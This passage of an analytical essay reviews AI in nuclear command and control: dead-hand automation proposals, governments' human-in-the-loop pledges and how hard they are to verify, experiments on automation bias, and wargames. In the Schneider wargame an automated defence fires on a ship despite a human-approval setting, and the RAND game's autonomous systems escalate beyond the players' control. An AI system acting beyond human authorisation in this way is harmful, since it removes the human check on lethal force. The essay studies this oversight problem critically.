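Suppose there have been 30 close calls. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that all 30 would end safely is about 4%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of 30 safe endings is about 20%, which is unremarkable, so 30 successes are too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that fails once in 20 times.

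Governments also have reasons to hide their close calls. Petrov's stayed secret until after the Cold War, and almost nothing has come out about China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. If the true number were 300, there would have been ten times as many close calls, but the average one must have been less dangerous, because even a 1% risk each time would leave only about a 5% chance that all 300 ended safely. Counting more close calls therefore hardly changes the estimate of the overall danger, which depends on the fact that some eight decades have passed without a nuclear war, a record few people would be alive to examine if a close call had ended in a large one.

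A different bias affects how well people seem to perform compared with machines, because officers who overrule a faulty computer become famous, while few people hear of a computer that corrects an officer or gives the right answer on an ordinary day. A Senate inquiry into the American alarms found 147 occasions in 18 months, about two a week, when staff had to assess whether a signal might be an attack. Staff dismissed nearly all of these signals routinely. Stories like Petrov's come from the few alarms that went further, so they can't show how often a person in his position would judge correctly.

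Lowther and McGiffin use a similar record to defend automation. In a second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they note that the United States has had about three dozen accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950 without an accidental nuclear explosion, and they credit redundant safety features. Such accidents, in which a bomber crashes or drops its weapons, test the switches inside a bomb, not whether software can tell an attack from a reflection off a cloud.

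### What governments say they automate

The official texts of 2026 describe automation in general terms. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse large streams of data. The previous commander had wanted AI to support faster and better decisions while keeping "a human decision in the loop" (*New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

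The other governments disclose less. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. None of the passages it quotes lists the functions a state has automated.

| State | Main text | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
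| United States | Report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | How much of the informing software may do |
| Russia | Report to the same conference | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" | Which decisions, and how Perimeter fits in |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States; 2025 white paper | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; humans take "ultimate responsibility" | Who exercises control, and at what stage |
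| United Kingdom | 2022 defence AI strategy | "Human political control" at all times, whatever the use of AI | What that requires of warning systems |
| France | 2022 paper with the United States and United Kingdom, cited again in 2026 | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Which actions are critical |
| India | February 2026 statement | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | The advice before a decision and the steps after it |
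| Pakistan | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | What "meaningful" requires, and whether support is a promise |

These are policy declarations, which a government can withdraw. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitments to renounce one. The 2026 NPT conference, where several of the statements appeared, ended without an agreed document.

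In its reply to the UN resolution, Russia called human control of weapons that use AI an important constraint, but opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law has no clear definition of the term. Kimball reports that a 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but that the published version leaves it out.

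### Three texts compared

In the best-known statement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The statement does not define "control" or "the decision", and the two governments published it only in their accounts of the meeting.

A month later Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) presents the act's nuclear provision as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on, but the wording differs. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the rule that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The safeguards also cover how weapons work and how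 forces check that an order is genuine. The section does not define "positive human actions" or specify how many people must take them, and it creates no inspections or penalties. It also endorses the "considered use" of AI in early warning.

The Lima statement covers making the decision, and section 1638 covers carrying it out. The difference would matter if a president chose responses to various attacks in peacetime and left software to match one of them to an incoming strike. A lawyer could argue that a human had controlled the decision years in advance, as the Lima statement requires, but would find it much harder to argue that a human had taken positive action in executing it. Neither text deals with a president who gives the order personally because a program has mistaken a cloud for a missile. The American report of 2026 comes closer because it also promises a human in the loop for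 informing the president, but an officer who passes on what the screen shows would seem to satisfy it.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the broadest text, demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It does not define control or oversight either, and Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

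The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. So no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although seven of them have made promises similar to one of its demands. The votes suggest that these states prefer to word their own commitments, but don't prove that the promises are empty. The resolution also called for reporting, continued UN discussion and the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and a state could have objected to any of these.

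A US Senate bill for fiscal 2027 would go further than section 1638 by restricting the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to a PolicyRisk summary.

### Whether a rival could check

A rival can read section 1638 and would notice if Congress repealed it, but can't see whether the armed forces follow it. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, thinks states could verify a freeze on missile launchers largely from a distance, because satellites can count silos. But satellites can't distinguish a launch centre where officers decide from one where they watch a program decide. Inspectors inside the building would have the same trouble checking software as checking the settings of a warning system.

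Kimball proposes keeping programs that assist early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, a rule that might be easier to inspect. Inspectors could in principle look for a cable between the two, though no nuclear state is likely to let them. He also wants governments to report regularly to a group of experts how they use AI in nuclear command. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), a September editorial in Arms Control Today, he writes that the nuclear states have not held sustained talks on putting the principle into practice.

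Some safeguards do not depend on trusting the other side. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, in which a government has independent experts search its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail. It doubts that human control means much if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if events move too fast for them to do otherwise. A state could examine both problems at home without disclosing what it found.

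Perry World House argues that agreements can stay useful for years despite the pace of AI, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. It adds that much of the testing practice for commercial AI is already public, so negotiators could refer to it without exposing secret programmes.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches makes brinkmanship harder, even if nobody can verify it. A leader who wanted to use an automated launch system as a threat would have to announce it, which would break the promise. Keeping the system secret would hide the breach but also make the threat useless.

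### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, think the United States should build a system that most of these promises would forbid, because the time available to respond to an attack is shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. The president now has less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, and might soon have too little time to decide at all.

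In 2019 they considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, but would have to accept many deaths before responding. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to, which they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place fast missiles close to its rivals to make them want arms control too, but this would fail if one of them refused. They offered AI as a fourth option, conceded that its "failures are numerous", and said that they cared less about which option the country chose than about the shrinking time to respond.

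By 2024 they had a more definite design, in which a new president would review possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the pre-selected response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, select the closest response and authorise it. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each stage, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. During a crisis the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, hoping it would hold back.

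The proposal drew comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*, including in Field's "Strangelove redux" (2019) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener were cautious about AI in nuclear command but wanted a technical debate. In a passage that Lowther and McGiffin quote, Reiner and Wehsener reject "just don't" as an answer. They are equally impatient with vague calls for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", a phrase from the 2019 article that made the proposal.

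The design is in one respect riskier than Perimeter. Perimeter required evidence of nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, whereas automatic mode would respond to weapons still in flight, which is what the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 reported. Lowther and McGiffin rely on the American practice of confirming a launch with both satellites and radar. This would probably have exposed the false alarm that clouds caused on Petrov's watch in 1983. It would have exposed the 1979 alarm, caused by test data, only if the algorithms took data directly from the sensors rather than from computers downstream.

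That alarm also supports part of their argument. Officers needed about six minutes to establish that it was false, as long as the hypersonic missile in that argument would take to arrive. But if automatic mode had been on and the test data had reached the algorithms, the United States might have launched its response before the officers finished checking.

Lowther and McGiffin want the system to work when leaders are dead or out of reach, yet it needs a person when its algorithms disagree. If someone with authority has survived, automatic mode is less necessary, and if nobody has, the system stops. Algorithms of different designs would be likely to disagree during an attack that had damaged the sensor network.

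Missile submarines reduce much of the worry about losing weapons in a first strike, but their crews still need an order to launch. The United States has airborne command posts and a line of presidential successors to provide one. If these are too vulnerable, it could copy the part of Perimeter that passes authority to surviving officers after nuclear explosions. This would preserve the ability to retaliate without letting a program launch missiles in response to a warning.

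Lowther and McGiffin have a stronger argument about preparation. They point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would have to learn on the job, in a crisis, with ten minutes to decide. Thinking through the choices in peacetime would help, and a screen that recalled those choices in a crisis might too, and neither requires an automatic mode.

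## Survey experiments on automated threats and trust in machine advice

Lowther and McGiffin hoped that an adversary would hold back from attacking once an American president had switched nuclear launch to automatic and announced it. No government has made such a threat, so there is no record of how people respond to one. Political scientists have instead presented hypothetical threats to voters and politicians. In other experiments, they have given soldiers and civilians advice from a machine and counted how often people followed it when it was wrong.

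### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain to find out whether a nuclear threat works better if a computer would carry it out. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend.

In one version, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he makes the same threat, but Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning sensors detected the missiles or aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies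 confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, which shows how credible they found the threat. They also said how strongly they supported or opposed Britain crossing the line with its allies, which shows whether the threat worked. Finally, they estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

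In the first survey, in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to read one of two versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. They used this softer wording again in October 2024 with 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Each MP read both versions in random order, since comparing two answers from the same person gives a more precise result in a small sample.

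The table shows how answers changed when a computer, and not Putin, would carry out the threat.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line** | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| **Willingness to yield** | Up | No clear change | Up (support for crossing the line fell about 9 points) |
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake** | Up over 13 points | Up | No clear change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

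In the 2023 survey, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Outright support differed less and was between 42% and 47% in both groups. Some of the increase in strong opposition therefore came from people who would not have supported crossing the line anyway.

The softer wording did not weaken the effect on credibility. In their August 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz put that effect at over 13 points in a public sample of more than 1,000, apparently the 2024 sample. The effect on willingness to yield was in the same direction as before, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

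Among the MPs, a nine-point fall is a net change of about ten people. If automation made no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about one time in fifty. Schwartz and Horowitz call changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest", and note that many people did not change their views.

### Open threats and automated ones

Before reading either version, participants read a vaguer one in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz can therefore compare the effects of automating a threat and making it explicit. In 2023, 35% of the public thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

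For the MPs, the comparison depends on how we measure support. On a seven-point scale, Putin's open threat moved them 0.39 points towards yielding, and automating the threat moved them another 0.18, about half as much. If we count only how many MPs supported crossing the line, the automated threat reduced support by about 13 percentage points compared with the vague warning, and automation accounts for roughly nine of those. A few MPs near the middle of the scale could produce this difference, so the nine-point figure probably overstates the effect of automation.

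Open threats also worked against Russia by making the public see it as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to strengthen these effects, but found no clear sign that it did. Perhaps the open threat had already moved people's answers so close to the ends of the scales that automation could move them little further. If the result is right, a leader who has already decided to make an open nuclear threat would face little extra hostility for automating it.

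### Why MPs might yield without believing the threat more

MPs became more willing to yield to the automated threat but, puzzlingly, did not think it more likely to end in nuclear use. The survey probably did not miss a large change in belief. It detected a rise of less than four points in the same MPs' estimates between the vague warning and Putin's open threat, so it should have detected anything close to the public's 12 points. The softer wording does not explain the result either, because the public read it in 2024 and still found the automated threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, though they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

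Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why the MPs yielded. One is that the MPs' best guesses were the same for both threats, but they were less sure about the computer, which is unfamiliar and which nobody can reason with. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any finite sacrifice.

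The comparison does not explain the difference between the two threats. If nuclear war were infinitely bad, a 39% chance of it would be enough reason to yield to Putin too. If it were only finitely bad, someone who cared about the average outcome would treat a known 39% risk the same as one equally likely to be 10% or 68%. The explanation therefore works only if MPs dislike unknown odds for their own sake. Many people do, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961, but the MPs gave only a single estimate, which does not show how sure they were of it.

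The point about reasoning with a computer may be more promising. An MP could think that a first nuclear strike was equally likely in both cases but that a computer would be harder to stop afterwards. Participants estimated the chance that "at least one" weapon would be used, so their answers would not have reflected a fear that ten would be.

The other explanation is that MPs may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from an unprecedented machine than from another threat by Putin. The 2024 public survey only partly supports this. Voters who read the same wording as the MPs found the automated threat more credible, which would make an MP's excuse more convincing, but they were not clearly more willing to yield themselves. Researchers could test this explanation by asking some MPs to imagine that their decision would stay secret. If it is correct, automation should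 have less effect on those MPs.

Fear of accidents does not explain the MPs' answers, because automation hardly changed their estimates of that risk. That fear is also not a simple reason for the public to yield, because a danger should affect the decision only if yielding removes it, as with the background risk in models like Powell's. In 2023, automation added 12.3 points to the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line, and slightly more to the perceived chance of mistaken use if NATO held back. Relative to holding back, crossing the line therefore looked no more dangerous than when Putin was in charge. A calculating participant would have had no new reason to yield unless they expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way.

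Yet the public did become more willing to yield. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that only a little over a quarter of this effect came from people finding the threat more credible. The estimate is rough because they could not assign people's beliefs at random, but it suggests that most of the effect had some other cause, such as a general dread of leaving nuclear weapons to a machine. If so, the MPs differed less from the public than it first appears. Chance may also have produced some of the pattern, since the effect on yielding was unclear in the largest of the three surveys.

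### What the participants did not have to doubt

The intelligence agencies' confirmation removes the hardest part of making an automated threat, proving that the machine exists and is on. If the effect were proportional to people's confidence that the system was on, the 12.3-point increase would fall to about 6 points at 50% confidence and about 1 point at 10%.

Schwartz and Horowitz made this choice deliberately, to compare two strong threats, and leave the effect of uncertainty to later research. Their 2026 essay cites the results to support their argument that suspicion of automation alone might be enough. That may be true, but the surveys did not test it, because nobody read a version in which the agencies were unsure. In the table for Chicken, a 1% suspicion was enough to make B yield, but about four in ten survey respondents still supported crossing the line after reading that the machine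 was on.

The surveys also recorded opinions at a single moment. Participants could not consult allies, offer Putin a way out or announce a British machine in reply. Only their opponent had a machine, which is the situation where an automated threat should work best. A survey of one side cannot show how often both sides would install machines and collide.

In a real crisis, a prime minister would make the decision, with secret advice and more to lose than the participants had, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that public opinion influences such decisions. The choice of countries may also affect the results. Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty duty to Estonia, which should both make people less willing to yield. But Russia has already built Perimeter, so people may find the threat easier to believe from Russia than from another state.

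### Advice about an aircraft

The British participants were judging an enemy's machine, whereas officers in a warning centre have to judge their own. They can err by trusting it too much (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback on each answer, they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

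After most answers, participants received advice that they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser either had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Because the advice was random, it contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds, so people may have switched in almost half of the disagreements. Participants who had got every practice answer wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after advice from the AI, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right.

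The study's best-known result relates people's background in AI, a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience, to how often they changed their answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the lowest score did so 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

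Changing an answer is not an error if the advice is right, so the curve measures willingness to follow advice and only indirectly measures bias. The top of the curve is based on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1.

People were most willing to follow a well-tested human adviser, but they preferred an AI to a human when both were still in testing. Those who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how much testing it had undergone. A more reliable warning program might make little difference to them until they had worked with it.

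### West Point cadets

The earlier survey sampled the public, who do not staff warning centres, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues concentrated on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Only about half of the rounds contained wrong advice, so the rates in those rounds are roughly twice as high. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated these rates at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

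The cadets were also much better at the task. They were right in 77% of practice rounds, while the public were right in 52%, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill. The cadets also followed human advice about as rarely as AI advice, which suggests a general reluctance to change their minds. They were nearly twice as likely to follow a well-tested adviser as one still in testing, whether it was human or AI.

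Kahn and colleagues think military training may have produced these results, which would be encouraging, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets, 72% of the cadets were men compared with 43% of the public group, and the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. A stronger test would train cadets in random order and compare those already trained with those still waiting.

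Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The figure is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the 524 we would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four cases out of nine).

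Better evidence of distrust comes from people in the armed forces. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. They were less averse when the software explained its recommendations.

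This result is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the way operators used Lavender reflected the confidence level their commanders had chosen to accept. If so, sceptical officers might still approve doubtful targets because their orders allow it, and testing officers one at a time would not reveal this.

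### Judging a missile warning

Unlike participants in the aircraft task, officers who receive a missile warning may be unable to check it by looking. *AI-nuclear integration*, the summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment closer to Petrov's situation. Its 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw an assessment that they believed came from an AI using the same indicators.

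After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a first strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% (11 of 35) launched, compared with 8.8% (3 of 34) of those who had no AI.

Four good results gave little reason for so much trust, since an adviser that is right only 80% of the time would still be right four times in a row in about 41% of cases. Officers who had used a system for years would have a longer record to judge it by, but perhaps no experience of the rare event it was built to detect.

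It is unclear whether the participants deferred to the AI because it was a machine, since the experiment had no group with a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise. A survey also can't reproduce the fear of starting a real war, which might make officers check more carefully or leave them less able to think.

A third group had seen the AI fail badly in one of the earlier crises, and only 9.1% of them launched in the fifth. Showing officers such failures in training would be cheap, and it may be especially useful for systems that seldom fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

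Training may still prevent fewer errors than a second opinion would. Suppose a warning system produces 1,000 false alarms, and officers accept them as often as participants in the aircraft task followed wrong advice. Officers like the public sample would accept about 182, and officers like the cadets about 83. If two officers like the cadets had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, they would accept about 7. Nobody knows the real rates for missile warnings. As with two warning sensors, most of this benefit would disappear if both officers made the same mistakes, so the second officer should see different data.

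Teaching officers to distrust a machine can also lead them to reject correct advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In the thesis experiment, participants had good reason to doubt the AI's final warning, so the experiment does not show whether people who had seen the AI fail would also have ignored it when it was right, for instance when it correctly identified an alarm as false.

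## Wargames with human players

The people in those surveys and aircraft tests answered alone, and no opponent replied. In a wargame, people usually work in teams, playing leaders or commanders in an invented crisis and choosing moves as it develops. Traditionally, another team replies, so players face an opponent who is also trying to win. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) describes wargaming as a way to study how people think under strategic conditions, rather than to find the best strategy.

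Games can also reveal possibilities their designers had not considered. Schelling, who ran wargames at RAND, said that people can't list things that have not occurred to them, no matter how intelligent they are. RAND researcher Yuna Wong recalls the remark in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

Group play can also affect the outcome. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game in which a player who wanted to use nuclear weapons was "overruled and impeached as head of executive" by the rest of the team. A survey of individuals would have recorded that player's support for nuclear use but not the team's decision to overrule it.

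### When machines did the shooting

Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues (2020) used a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* to find out whether making decisions at machine speed could make a crisis escalate just as fast. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give those systems.

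The fighting in the game eventually killed people, and Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The designers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Wong adds that the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. She and her colleagues conclude that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

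This is the most direct support for the worry about speed from a game with human players, but it comes from a single exploratory game. There was no matching game in which crews operated the same forces, so it is hard to know how much the machines contributed. A game with crewed ships might also have escalated to the first deaths, perhaps more slowly. The weapons were imaginary too, so their behaviour must have depended on what the people running the game thought they would do.

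Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution has run games about AI and crisis escalation for several years, with people playing countries on both sides. The journalist Joshua Keating joined one in autumn 2025 and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), a feature for Vox. In the game's "May 2026" scenario, his team played the generals who advise President Xi Jinping.

In the scenario, the United States has announced a missile package for Taiwan, China has responded with large military exercises, and an American aircraft carrier has arrived with Australian and Japanese forces. The Chinese naval commander asks to switch on an AI hub that can coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. The hub was 95% accurate in tests but has never been used in combat. If that means it misidentifies one in 20 ships and aircraft, and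 its errors are independent, it would have about a 64% chance of making at least one mistake when classifying 20 of them.

Every group chose a setting that required a person to give the final order to fire, and none gave up that control as the crisis worsened. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned anyway and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard. American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and the two countries came close to war.

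Keating says the story came from the game's script, so the designers had presumably planned the malfunction regardless of what the players decided. The game therefore shows that a group of congressional staffers and China specialists, offered a faster defence in a tense crisis, preferred to keep the human check, but not how often such a check would fail. The planned failure is at least plausible, because a human-approval setting works only if the software follows it. In the terms used earlier, this is accidental escalation, whereas the RAND game produced inadvertent escalation.

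### Signals from ships without crews

Wong and colleagues report that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that an enemy who fires on a crewed ship has to consider the consequences of killing its crew, just as an invader has to consider the consequences of killing the few soldiers stationed in its path. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba was frightening partly because it put sailors where shooting might start.

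Two incidents in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* illustrate the difference. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea, and no one was killed or captured. If a state sends only drones to a disputed area, its rival may be more willing to shoot at them.

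But Wong and colleagues also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both findings could be right, because an ally may be satisfied as long as capable forces remain, while an enemy deciding whether to fire thinks about who would die.

Players in the RAND game also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Giving a ship more freedom to fire is a mild version of throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken. But the rival can't see the setting from outside, so it has to take the owner's word for any change, including a reduction meant to calm the crisis.

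Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They list this as an implication for deterrence, separately from what they learned in the game, so it is better to treat it as expert judgement. People misread signals too. The Soviet submarine captain off Cuba mistook flares for an attack, but Arkhipov then recognised an apology sent by searchlight, which an uncrewed submarine could have done only if its programmers had anticipated such a message.

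The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, ran a game with the Hoover Institution in which China and the United States both had large fleets of uncrewed vessels and aircraft in a crisis over the Philippines. Remote operators see much less than a crew would, and existing rules for avoiding collisions often assume that a crew is present. Some require lookouts, for example, which an uncrewed vessel can't have.

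The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China refused to. That way, at least one side's machines would not add to the confusion. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by adopting the rules because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway.

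That is a good argument about accidents but a weaker one about Chicken, because if American vessels always avoid collisions and everyone knows it, a Chinese captain can make them move by steering at them. The rules would have to cover what a vessel does when somebody deliberately exploits its caution, and perhaps when it calls for a person.

### When the rival's software is a mystery

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research institute, tested whether players behave differently when they know how a rival uses AI. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, describes two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability.

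The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the researchers had scripted.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups applied similar pressure on average, but players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group. The players who knew expected Purple's AI-assisted network to detect small moves. Those who did not know made more medium-strength moves to test Purple. Players in both groups wanted to send extra surveillance forces, although some feared that Purple's software would misclassify this as preparation to attack.

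In the second round, Purple fired missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, warning radars and airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In each round, players rated the danger of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the responses in the third round did. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes. Those who did not know chose stronger strikes, though still without nuclear weapons, arguing that hitting hard would make up for what they did not know and persuade Purple to stop.

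CSIS says its results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment can't support so broad a conclusion, because both groups faced a rival that had AI. It compared knowing about the rival's AI with not knowing.

The sample was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. If players' ratings typically differed from the average by about a point, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about a point for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Players within a group also talked to one another, so their answers were not fully independent, and the difference would probably have to be even larger.

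The difference in strikes warrants the same caution. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and only this one reached statistical significance. If knowledge made no difference and the tests were independent, six tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The result is plausible, but researchers should replicate it before governments rely on it.

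In discussion, some players who knew about the AI wanted to confuse the software advising Purple's leaders, hoping to slow the crisis. Some in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would worsen its algorithms' advice by leaving them with old data. CSIS adds that blinding a rival could set off a "dead hand". That fear is reasonable because Perimeter treated the loss of communication links as one sign that Moscow had fallen.

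### A way to disable the enemy's missiles

Schneider and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 580 players in 115 teams. It dealt with cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, but some teams responded by automating their forces. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State" for about three hours. In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State", stirred up an uprising in a border region and took control of the region. In the second, Other State invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

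The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a way into the neighbour's nuclear command network that would probably prevent a launch for an unknown length of time. Some teams learned that their own network had the same weakness. Others had both the exploit and the weakness, or neither. The table shows what the teams did.

| | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Launched a nuclear attack, second scenario |
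|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploit only** | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| **Exploit and weakness** | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| **Weakness only** | 28% | None given | 0% |
| **Neither** | 28% | None given | 0% |

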